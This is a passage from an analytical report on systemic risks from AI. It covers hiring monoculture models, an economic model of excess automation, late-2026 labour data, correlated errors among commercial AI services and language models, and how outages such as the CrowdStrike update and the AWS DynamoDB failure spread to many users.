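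The weak point is the assumption that someone higher on the list is at least as good on average. Kleinberg and colleagues secure it with a condition they call stochastic consistency. Take any two candidates, and hold fixed both the two places they occupy and everyone else's place. The ranking must be at least as likely to put the better one in the higher place as the other way round. If candidate a is worth at least as much as candidate b, and place i is higher than place j, then

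P(a in i, b in j | the rest) ≥ P(b in i, a in j | the rest).

Both the Mallows model and rankings with Gaussian errors meet this condition. A biased screening tool might not, for example if it tended to prefer weaker candidates with familiar names.

Without the condition, the loss has no fixed limit. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case, which they admit is unrealistic, in which a shared ranking puts one good candidate first and several worthless ones next. Every firm uses it in the hope of hiring first, and all but one hire someone worthless. If the firms had used their private rankings, they would all have hired someone useful, even though those rankings list the decent candidates in reverse order. In this case, the loss grows in proportion to the number of firms.

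A milder bias has a smaller effect. If a ranking is always at least 1 − δ times as likely to put a pair in the right order as in the wrong one, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/(1 − δ)². This limit is 2 when δ is 0 and rises to 5 when δ is 0.5, which means the ranking may be twice as likely to get a pair wrong as right.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude from their result that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets like this one. That is fair for the examples calculated so far, but a factor of 2 still allows the loss of half the value of all hires. They also show that losses can come close to this limit. Suppose a huge pool contains one candidate worth 1, another worth almost as much, and others worth nothing. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and the rest in random order. Another puts both good candidates near the top. If every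 firm used the second ranking, they would hire both good candidates. But when the others use the first ranking, each firm does best by using it too, and together the firms almost always hire only one of the two.

The limit also applies only when no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for workers who cost more than they produce, and in that case sharing an algorithm can turn a total gain into a total loss. Neither paper's measure of welfare includes the applicants, such as someone every firm rejects because of the same error. The limit of 2 also no longer holds if the shared algorithm malfunctions and ranks people backwards, because stochastic consistency then fails.

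The three-candidate example shows harm from interaction, but it does not meet the first section's test for systemic risk, because a labour market that misses seven more good hires in a thousand still matches workers with jobs.

### Saving on wages and losing customers

In a second model, from *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), firms make no hiring errors and need not share an algorithm. Workers are also customers, so when a firm replaces a worker with AI, it keeps all of the saving, but the worker's lost spending reduces sales at every firm in the industry.

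Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and an AI system can do the same task for $80, saving the firm $20. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income through a new job or benefits, so their income falls by $70. They spend half their income on this industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales for each automated task. If ten firms share sales equally, the firm that automated loses only $3.50 of that, so it is $16.50 better off. Every firm makes the same calculation and automates. Each then saves $20 per task but loses $35 in sales, which leaves it $15 worse off than if nobody had automated.

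This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by choosing one option whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if no one had chosen it. Firms could foresee this outcome and still automate. They could promise each other to hold back, but each would gain by breaking the promise. Social media may trap users differently, since a person may stay on a platform mainly because everyone else does.

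In general, let w be the wage and c the cost of AI, so the saving is s = w − c. Let λ be the share of income that workers spend in the industry and η the share of lost income that they recover. The industry loses ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales for each automated task. With N firms, each firm's share of that loss is only ℓ/N, so it automates if s is greater than ℓ/N, or equivalently if N is greater than ℓ/s. In the example, ℓ/s is 1.75, so two firms are enough for automation to go ahead. A monopolist would bear the full $35 loss and keep its workers. More competition makes the problem worse, contrary to the usual rule in economics.

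Real firms rarely automate everything, because some tasks are harder to hand over than others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas represent this with an integration cost that rises with the share of tasks automated. If firm i automates a share αᵢ of its L tasks and the industry average is ᾱ, its profit is

πᵢ = Π₀ + L(sαᵢ − ℓᾱ − kαᵢ²/2),

where Π₀ is its profit if nobody automates and k sets how fast the integration cost rises. Each firm on its own chooses α = (s − ℓ/N)/k, while firms acting together would choose (s − ℓ)/k. The excess is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. With seven firms, AI at $30 a task and a k of $100, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, when 35% would give them all the highest profit. They still earn more than they would without AI, but only about a quarter of the extra profit they could have had.

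All the owners therefore lose only if AI is just a little cheaper than workers. If AI costs $30 a task, the $70 saving is larger than the $35 in lost sales, so the owners gain even if everyone automates, although the displaced workers do not. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that better AI increases excess automation, but this comes from a separate effect. If AI also produces more per task, each firm automates further to win sales from its rivals, and those gains cancel out when all firms do it.

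They also find that a universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change firms' decisions to automate, because neither alters what a firm gains from replacing one more worker. In the baseline model, the only policy that removes all the excess automation is a tax on each automated task equal to the harm to rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N), or $31.50 in the ten-firm example.

In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent at least a share ℓ/s of their profits there, the excess automation would disappear. With AI at $30 a task, spending half would be enough, but at $80 even spending everything would not. If displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, each firm's automation brings its rivals new customers, and firms automate too little.

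Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call their simplifications conservative, partly because layoffs in one industry also cut spending in others. That seems too confident. A model that included other industries would also have to include everything the owners buy from them, including data centres that somebody has to build. The model also omits governments and central banks, which try to support spending when it falls. Firms in the basic model sell as many goods as before, only at lower prices. Customers who keep their jobs benefit from those prices, but the model measures welfare by adding up wages and profits in money, which leaves that benefit out.

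### Jobs and spending in late 2026

This trap operates only if AI displaces many workers and their lost wages reduce firms' sales. There is some evidence of such displacement in the United States, but very little evidence that lost wages are reducing sales.

The latest monthly job figures are weak but hard to blame on AI. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Government employment fell by 12,000, while private firms added 6,000 jobs. Unemployment fell to 4.0% because about 178,000 people left the labour force. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

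Longer trends in office work look more like an effect of AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would imply. The researchers attribute the gap to slower hiring rather than layoffs, and caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

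Comparing occupations helps separate the effect of AI from the effects of causes that touch all occupations. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially among young workers. People in these occupations take longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs any faster. This comparison cannot rule out other causes that hit the same occupations hardest, such as technology companies hiring less after the pandemic.

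Recent graduates, whom many expected to suffer first, show no clear damage. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in their unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when the count included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This doesn't contradict Kaymak, because graduates enter many occupations and a problem in a few may not show up in the average.

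Layoffs that employers attribute to AI are also few. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 since May 2023, or about 5,000 a month. In October 2026 there were only around 1,200. These counts are rough because companies may prefer to attribute cuts to AI that they would have made anyway, and because the counts miss jobs that firms never filled.

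The second requirement, falling sales, has even less support. If lost wages were leaving firms short of customers, one would expect inflation to be lower than 3.7% and unemployment to be higher than 4%, although inflation can have other causes. Hourly wages rose by only 3% over the year, so the average worker can buy slightly less than before, but the drop is much smaller than in the model. For now, AI is also creating some demand for labour, and Rainey reports that investment in it helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

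Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledged in March 2026 that displacement had not reached the scale their model requires. They suggest that falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so that combination would be hard to explain in any other way. They would look for it first in customer support, software services and banks' back offices, where many competing firms are automating the same work at once.

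## Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

Different AI systems make the same mistakes much more often than they would by chance, even when rival companies built them. In the previous section's hiring example, firms lost the benefit of independent judgement by sharing one algorithm. Firms that each buy a different system may lose much of that benefit too.

Suppose a hospital has two AI systems read every X-ray, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of X-rays. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%. For two systems with the same error rate p and a correlation ρ between their errors, the formula is

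P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Suppose a hospital buys a second AI system to catch the errors of the first, and each system is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, the second system misses 10% of the first system's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it misses 55%. In general, when two systems each have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong on the same case with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation.

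### Commercial systems

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured this overlap in products already on sale. It used an audit conducted from 2020 to 2022 of services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++. Three services recognised spoken commands, three identified emotions in photographs of faces, and three judged whether text was positive or negative. For each of eleven test sets, the researchers counted the cases that all three services got wrong and compared that count with the number expected if the errors were independent. The table shows four of these test sets. Its figure for independent errors is the product of the three services' error rates.

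| Test set | Task | Error rates of the three services | All wrong if independent | All wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Judging text | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| FER+ | Reading faces | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| DIGIT | Recognising speech | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| SHOP | Judging text | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% |

Shared errors were least excessive on IMDB, where they were about three times as common as they would be if the services failed independently. On two of the other ten datasets, both of speech with few errors, they were more than a hundred times as common. As a rough rule, both other services also failed on about half the cases the best service got wrong, so a customer who switched after an error had only an even chance of finding a service that worked.

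Better products did little for customers whom every service had failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service corrected 303 of its errors on one set of 12,000 texts, but none of these was a text that both its rivals had also got wrong. Across all the improvements in the audit, cases that both rivals got wrong made up 27% of the errors a service could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct.

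Some of the overlap may come from hard cases. If 20% of X-rays were so blurred that any system got them wrong half the time, and every system read the rest perfectly, two systems with nothing in common would each be wrong 10% of the time. They would both be wrong on the same X-ray 5% of the time, so their errors would have a correlation of 0.44. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person. They had no trouble labelling a random sample of the faces that all three services got wrong. The cause makes no difference to the customer, but it matters for the remedy, since a wider choice of suppliers won't help with an X-ray that nobody can read.

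People share errors too. Toups and colleagues also compared AI models with board-certified dermatologists on photographs of skin conditions, and the doctors were more likely than the models to be right or wrong on the same cases. So replacing doctors with several different models would not necessarily make errors more alike. But the models' results overlapped more on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the doctors' overlap was the same for both. A second opinion from another model would therefore help a patient with darker skin less than one with lighter skin.

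### Language models

The services in that audit were specialised tools that predate ChatGPT. For large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the broadest measurement is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It uses three sets of data:

- 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models;
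- 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford;
- 20 models' ratings of how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. Models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree 12.7% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and a third of the time on Helm, where questions have fewer options. On average, pairs actually agreed 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

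This rate can't go into the formula above, because it is calculated only from cases where both models are wrong. It is more useful for judging whether one model can check another, since comparing their answers won't reveal an error if both give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues tested this by using some models to grade the answers of others. The grading models overrated models less accurate than themselves, and often overrated those from their own company most, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

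A shared origin explains part of the agreement. On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and two with the same underlying architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, whereas two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. One Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

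Kim and colleagues conclude that models make increasingly similar errors as they improve. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern using a measure that accounts for how confident the models are. This trend is worrying if it has continued, because buyers prefer the most accurate models, and those available in late 2026 are far stronger than any in either study.

The link with accuracy may be partly an effect of the tests, though. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are on hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility. Mistakes in the answer key would also make strong models appear to share errors. If 2% of the official answers were wrong and a model that scored 90% knew the true ones, a fifth of the answers marked wrong would be correct, and other strong models would be marked wrong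 for the same answers. For a model that scored 60%, the share would be at most a twentieth. The overall level of agreement is harder to explain in these ways, since even the weakest pairs of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance would predict.

### Open-ended questions

Many requests to a chatbot have no correct answer, so researchers test whether different models produce the same ideas. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations, selected 100, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. The paper gives detailed results for 25 of the models. They compared answers using software that converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Pairs of similar texts score close to 1, and unrelated pairs score close to 0.

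Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for an advertisement for iPhone cases, DeepSeek's model in China and OpenAI's in the United States both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The image of time as a river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant image and many rare ones, with the weaver in 13.6% of answers. They also tested eleven other subjects, including love, hope and food, and found that metaphors for time were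 among the least varied.

Their more serious objection is that the reference point for the similarity scores is too low. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different questions, which score only about 0.11, but any two answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and these had a median score of 0.70 to 0.72. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore unremarkable. A smaller effect remains, because the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

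Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real, partly because neither study asked people the same questions. Wenger and Kenett (2025) did compare models with people on creative tasks, and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. Jiang and colleagues probably overstated a real effect. The effect may also be fairly easy to reduce, since Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers just by changing the prompt.

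AI systems can give similar answers without making a mistake, as when they compare time to a river. The similarity does harm when an answer's value depends on being different from others, as with a marketing slogan or a trading strategy.

### Buying from several suppliers

A company might use several AI suppliers on the theory that they won't all fail together. Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen questioned that theory in *The AI Resilience Challenge*, published on 23 November 2026. According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, they distinguish concentration from correlation. Concentration means that many firms rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that systems from different providers fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision rules.

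A firm can find concentration by tracing its suppliers and their suppliers, but correlation is harder to notice because nothing stops working. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that it may become apparent only when complaints, claims or lawsuits pile up at different companies. This is a particular concern for insurers, which can cover many clients because those clients rarely all claim at once. A weakness shared by several AI products could bring claims from otherwise unrelated businesses at the same time.

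The report's evidence is expert opinion. The researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September 2026. They sorted risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how far losses could spread, but they did not estimate how likely any failure is. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) also notes that the study did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost.

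In Kim and colleagues' results on the Hugging Face questions, two models of average accuracy, from different makers and with different architectures, still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time when both were wrong. That is roughly three times the chance rate. Switching to another company's model removes only a small part of the similarity.

Zurich and St. Gallen suggest watching the insurance market for early signs of trouble, such as higher premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions. There was little sign of new exclusions in August 2026, at least in cyber insurance. Cueto cites a Reuters report that QBE, MSIG, Beazley and other insurers were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI. That is mildly reassuring, although insurers could be slow to notice a risk that shows up only when many claims arrive at once.

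### People whom every system rejects

The best-known worry about shared errors is that some people will be rejected everywhere they apply. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe Kyle Behm, an American job applicant rejected by one employer after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

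Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that algorithms used across a whole sector could shut people out of it. In the same year, Bommasani and colleagues warned that these algorithms could "institutionalize systemic exclusion and reinscribe social hierarchy". In a simple example from Toups and colleagues, three companies each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates. If they all reject the same two, those two get no offers. If each company rejects a different pair, everyone gets at least one. The error rate is 20% in both cases, but the difference between no offers and one matters far more to a candidate than the difference between one and two.

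Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés. Twenty employers each interview a quarter of the applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers choose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If each interviews the quarter ranked highest by a randomly chosen language model, about 20% get none. If they all use the same model, they interview the same quarter and the other 75% get none. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere may be unsuited to the job.

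Hedden and Raghavan reply that people need jobs, and that interviews matter mainly as a way to get them. When the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people go without work however firms choose. If a firm's first choice takes another job, the firm hires the next person on its list, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up jobless, whether the firms share a ranking or each have their own. The three-company example seems to show otherwise only because it has enough offers for all ten candidates in one case and for eight in the other.

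Kim and colleagues' second simulation has 60 applicants for 30 jobs, so 30 people go without a job under every hiring method. The successful applicants did better when all employers used the same model, because those at the top of the list received many offers and could take the one they liked best. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

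The fixed-jobs argument works well for hiring but is weaker for lending. Hedden and Raghavan treat the two similarly because lenders have roughly a set amount to lend, but a bank that turns down a good borrower by mistake can buy government bonds instead, so nobody else gets the loan. The argument doesn't apply at all to services without a limited number of places. If every speech recogniser fails to understand a person's accent, no one else benefits, and a missed diagnosis doesn't give another patient a correct one. Hedden and Raghavan accept that exclusion could be worse where nothing limits how many people can succeed, and leave medicine and criminal justice for later work.

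Even if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared hiring algorithm may change who is left without one. Bommasani and colleagues fear that the same social groups will miss out. Hedden and Raghavan show that this depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a group, while a mixture of algorithms might exclude none. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture could by bad luck. They add that bias is easier to find and correct when a single ranking determines who is hired.

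Hedden and Raghavan are less convincing on whether the same individuals lose out year after year. They argue that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work, so people's positions will change. They also construct a case in which two different algorithms both reverse their rankings and the same person is still left jobless. The case shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is common. An algorithm that marks someone down for a lasting health condition will probably do so again next year, and if every employer uses it, another year's experience may not be enough to compensate.

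### The cost of lost information

Firms that all use the same ranking of candidates can fill every job and still hire the wrong people. Hedden and Raghavan take this objection more seriously, because a single ranking contains less information than many independent ones. Peng and Garg (2024) modelled a market in which each firm makes independent errors when scoring candidates. In their model, the chance that only the best candidates find jobs approaches 100% as the number of firms grows, because when one firm underrates a good candidate, another will rate them highly.

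The result depends on the errors being fairly small. If scores are occasionally wrong by a huge amount, the highest scores go to the candidates with the luckiest errors, and in a large market hiring becomes no better than a lottery. Accuracy can also matter more than variety. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, the best applicants were most likely to find jobs when employers used the latest models from different companies, even though those models agreed with one another more than a random selection of models did. They were least likely to find jobs when all employers used the same randomly chosen model.

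Sharing information can also stop people from trying things. Suppose everyone in a town chooses whichever of two restaurants has the better average rating. If the better restaurant has a bad first week and everyone sees the same ratings, nobody may ever go back. If the town consists of several groups that each see only their own members' ratings, one group will probably discover the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that when people choose between two options over a long enough period, a single shared pool of information is more likely to miss the better option than several separate pools. They consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, but note that large platforms such as Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately try out less proven options.

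### Combining the algorithms

Hedden and Raghavan propose that firms combine their algorithms into an ensemble, a single algorithm that might, for example, give each candidate the average of all the scores. In their simulation of 1,000 candidates, firms sharing an ensemble hired the best people, firms using separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms sharing one ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse. The ensemble did best because every hiring decision drew on all the available information, whereas a firm with its own algorithm used only its own share.

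The simulation assumes that the algorithms' errors are independent, which Hedden and Raghavan themselves call implausible. Averaging k scores whose errors have correlation ρ multiplies the typical error by

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging ten independent algorithms reduces the typical error by 68%. In Kim and colleagues' résumé test, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies were correlated at about 0.65. At that level, averaging ten models reduces the error by only 17%, and no number of models could reduce it by more than 20%. The true correlation may be lower, because Kim and colleagues measured errors against human ratings, and a mistake in a human rating makes all the models appear wrong in the same direction. Even so, an ensemble of language models is likely to gain much less than the simulation suggests.

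Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that anyone could build the ensemble in practice. One firm may give candidates a personality test while another looks at their social media, and a central designer may not find it worthwhile to collect both. Combining the judgements of human recruiters would be harder still, because each recruiter would have to assess every candidate, which is the work an algorithm is meant to save.

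They expect competition to preserve some variety even without an ensemble, since a firm with new information can find good candidates its rivals overlook. That will happen when the new information helps the firm that pays for it, but in the previous section's hiring trap it doesn't, because each firm does better with the shared algorithm. An ensemble might also reduce errors of judgement, but every firm would depend on whoever runs it and would have to stop hiring during an outage.

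## How does one failure spread to many users?

One failure can reach many users in three ways. A supplier they share can stop working. The users of a failed service can switch to alternatives, which then overload. A fault can also pass directly from one connected system to another.

A firm needs different protection depending on how the failure spreads. A backup supplier helps when the main supplier stops, as long as the backup doesn't depend on the same equipment. It helps less when thousands of other firms have chosen the same backup. If AI agents are passing a fault to one another, a second supplier may not help at all, and the outcome depends mostly on how quickly somebody finds and disconnects the faulty agents.

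### A few large suppliers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive well over half of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, the rented computers and storage that most online services run on. Only a few companies sell access to the most capable AI models, and they too need large data centres, which they own or rent.

Moving to a large provider might cut a firm's downtime from 20 hours a year to 10, but if a thousand firms move to the same provider, they are all down during the same 10 hours.

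Market shares can understate how much firms depend on the same infrastructure, because their suppliers may share a supplier. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" after an outage at its Memphis computing centre in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Other organisations evidently relied on the same site. A firm that used Grok and kept one of those partners as its backup would have depended on the same data centre for both.

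### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

One of the most disruptive shared failures of recent years came from ordinary software, not an AI model. Companies install CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, on their computers to detect attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version released in February 2024, which introduced a new type of rule for spotting suspicious activity. The new rule type had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for five months because, in tests and the first few updates, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value.

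On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did use the 21st field. Its checking software approved the rule because it was built on the mistaken assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read the 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, so the whole computer crashed too.

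The CrowdStrike update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage*. These were less than 1% of the more than one billion devices that run Windows, but many belonged to organisations that other people depend on. Television stations went off the air, flights were disrupted and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. About 99% of Falcon installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

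The CrowdStrike failure meets the first section's test for systemic risk, at least for some airlines and hospitals. It had a common cause, stopped services from working, and harmed passengers and patients who were not CrowdStrike customers.

A staged release could have prevented most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rule to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. It now releases such updates to small groups before larger ones and lets customers choose when to install them.

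Staged releases may work less well for AI models than for other software. Users notice when a computer crashes, but if an updated model starts to reject slightly too many loan applications, a staged release would catch the problem only if someone checked the decisions made at each stage.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 that lasted fourteen and a half hours, although engineers fixed the original fault in less than three hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the outage in detail.

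The outage began with DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Other computers find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. An automatic program keeps these addresses current, and AWS runs three independent copies of it in case one fails. At 11:48 pm Pacific time, one copy, running unusually slowly, replaced the current list of addresses with an old one. A second copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that list. DynamoDB no longer had an address, and the software could not repair the error on its own.

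Customers' applications and many of AWS's own services could no longer connect to DynamoDB. Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 am.

By then, the failure had created a second problem. AWS manages its physical servers through leases, which are registrations that a program has to keep active by checking each server every few minutes. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring throughout the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse". Customers' existing virtual servers kept running, but attempts to start new ones failed. The engineers had no established procedure for recovering from this collapse. They limited incoming requests, restarted parts of the management system and had all the leases back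 by 5:28 am.

Automatic safety measures then caused a third problem. AWS put some new servers into service before their network connections were ready, and the servers failed its health checks. The checking system began removing equipment from use and then putting it back, even though much of it was healthy. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic shift of traffic away from some locations and left some applications with too little capacity. Engineers resolved the connection errors at 9:36 am by switching off the automatic shift.

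The outage disabled the messaging app Signal for hours and disrupted Amazon's own video and music services, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not log in with one common type of account anywhere in the world, because Redshift checked those accounts through Virginia. Even customers who had chosen a European data centre to avoid this kind of problem would have been affected.

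About twelve of the outage's fourteen and a half hours came after engineers had restored DynamoDB's addresses. The length of an outage can therefore depend more on how much work has piled up than on the first fault.

### When users move to an alternative

The alternatives to a failed service may not have room for its users. Suppose n services of equal size each use a share u of their capacity. If one fails and all its users move to the others, each of the others then runs at

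u × n/(n − 1)

of its capacity. They overload if u is greater than 1 − 1/n. With three services, this happens if they normally run at more than two-thirds of capacity, and with ten, at more than 90%.

The problem is worse when most users rely on one service. If one service has 60% of all users and two others have 20% each, the failure of the largest could leave each of the smaller ones with two and a half times its usual number of users. Software that automatically retries failed requests adds more traffic. If it retries each failed request three times, a struggling service may receive four times as many requests.

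OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had this problem within its own systems. ChatGPT checks who is logged in using several copies of a database. In one incident described on OpenAI's status page, its cloud provider took one copy offline for routine maintenance, and the traffic moved to the others, suddenly increasing their load. OpenAI's software then retried the failed requests, adding to the traffic. OpenAI reports that in another incident, on 14 July 2026, a configuration change sent ChatGPT's web traffic to too small a part of the available capacity, and some users could not load the site for about 40 minutes.

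A longer failure began at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers at 7:44 am Pacific time on 23 July 2026, when network maintenance went wrong and disrupted traffic in and out of one region. Some users got errors from ChatGPT, from the coding tool Codex and from the interface that other businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. Service first recovered at 11:16 am, but then, as at AWS, a safety measure prolonged the outage. The provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic disrupted the network again, and service did not fully recover until about 2:26 pm, according to OpenAI.

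In these incidents, load moved within one company's systems. We have no clear case yet of one AI company's failure overloading a rival, though the morning of 3 September 2026 looked like a possible example, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. Outages are common, but Walker (2026) noted at the time, in *Widespread AI outage underway*, that it is unusual for all three to be down at once.

Users switching between chatbots are unlikely to have caused the overlapping outages. ChatGPT failed last, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, so its users could not have started the other failures by leaving it. Claude and Grok users may have added to the load on ChatGPT, but OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, which it fixed in about half an hour. Anthropic, which makes Claude, blamed an infrastructure problem. Grok was down the longest,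 for three hours and 37 minutes, on the morning of the Memphis outage.

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the failures were a coincidence or had a hidden common cause. By a rough calculation, if each service had two two-hour outages a month, starting at random times, all three would be down together about once in 460 years. If all the outages fell within a 40-hour working week, it would happen about once in 26 years, and with four outages a month instead of two, about once in three years. A coincidence is therefore possible if these services fail often enough. It is also more plausible if the Memphis fault disrupted one of the other two services, since only one failure would then be left to chance. Such a disruption seems a reasonable guess, but none of the companies has confirmed it.

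### Outages and hurried repairs in November 2026

Several large organisations had technical failures within a week in November 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had problems on 16 November, followed by Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) on the 17th.

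The US government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. The causes the companies gave also appear to be separate. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI had not caused the outage. JPMorgan Chase had a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. These accounts mostly came from the affected organisations themselves within days of the outages, so later investigations could reach different conclusions.

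AI played an indirect part in the NSA's outage. In October, AI had helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations were under pressure to install the repairs quickly. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's network, did "not come back up" after this work. On 17 November, US authorities urged organisations to repair a flaw in Java, another widely used language. A security company had found that flaw with the help of AI.

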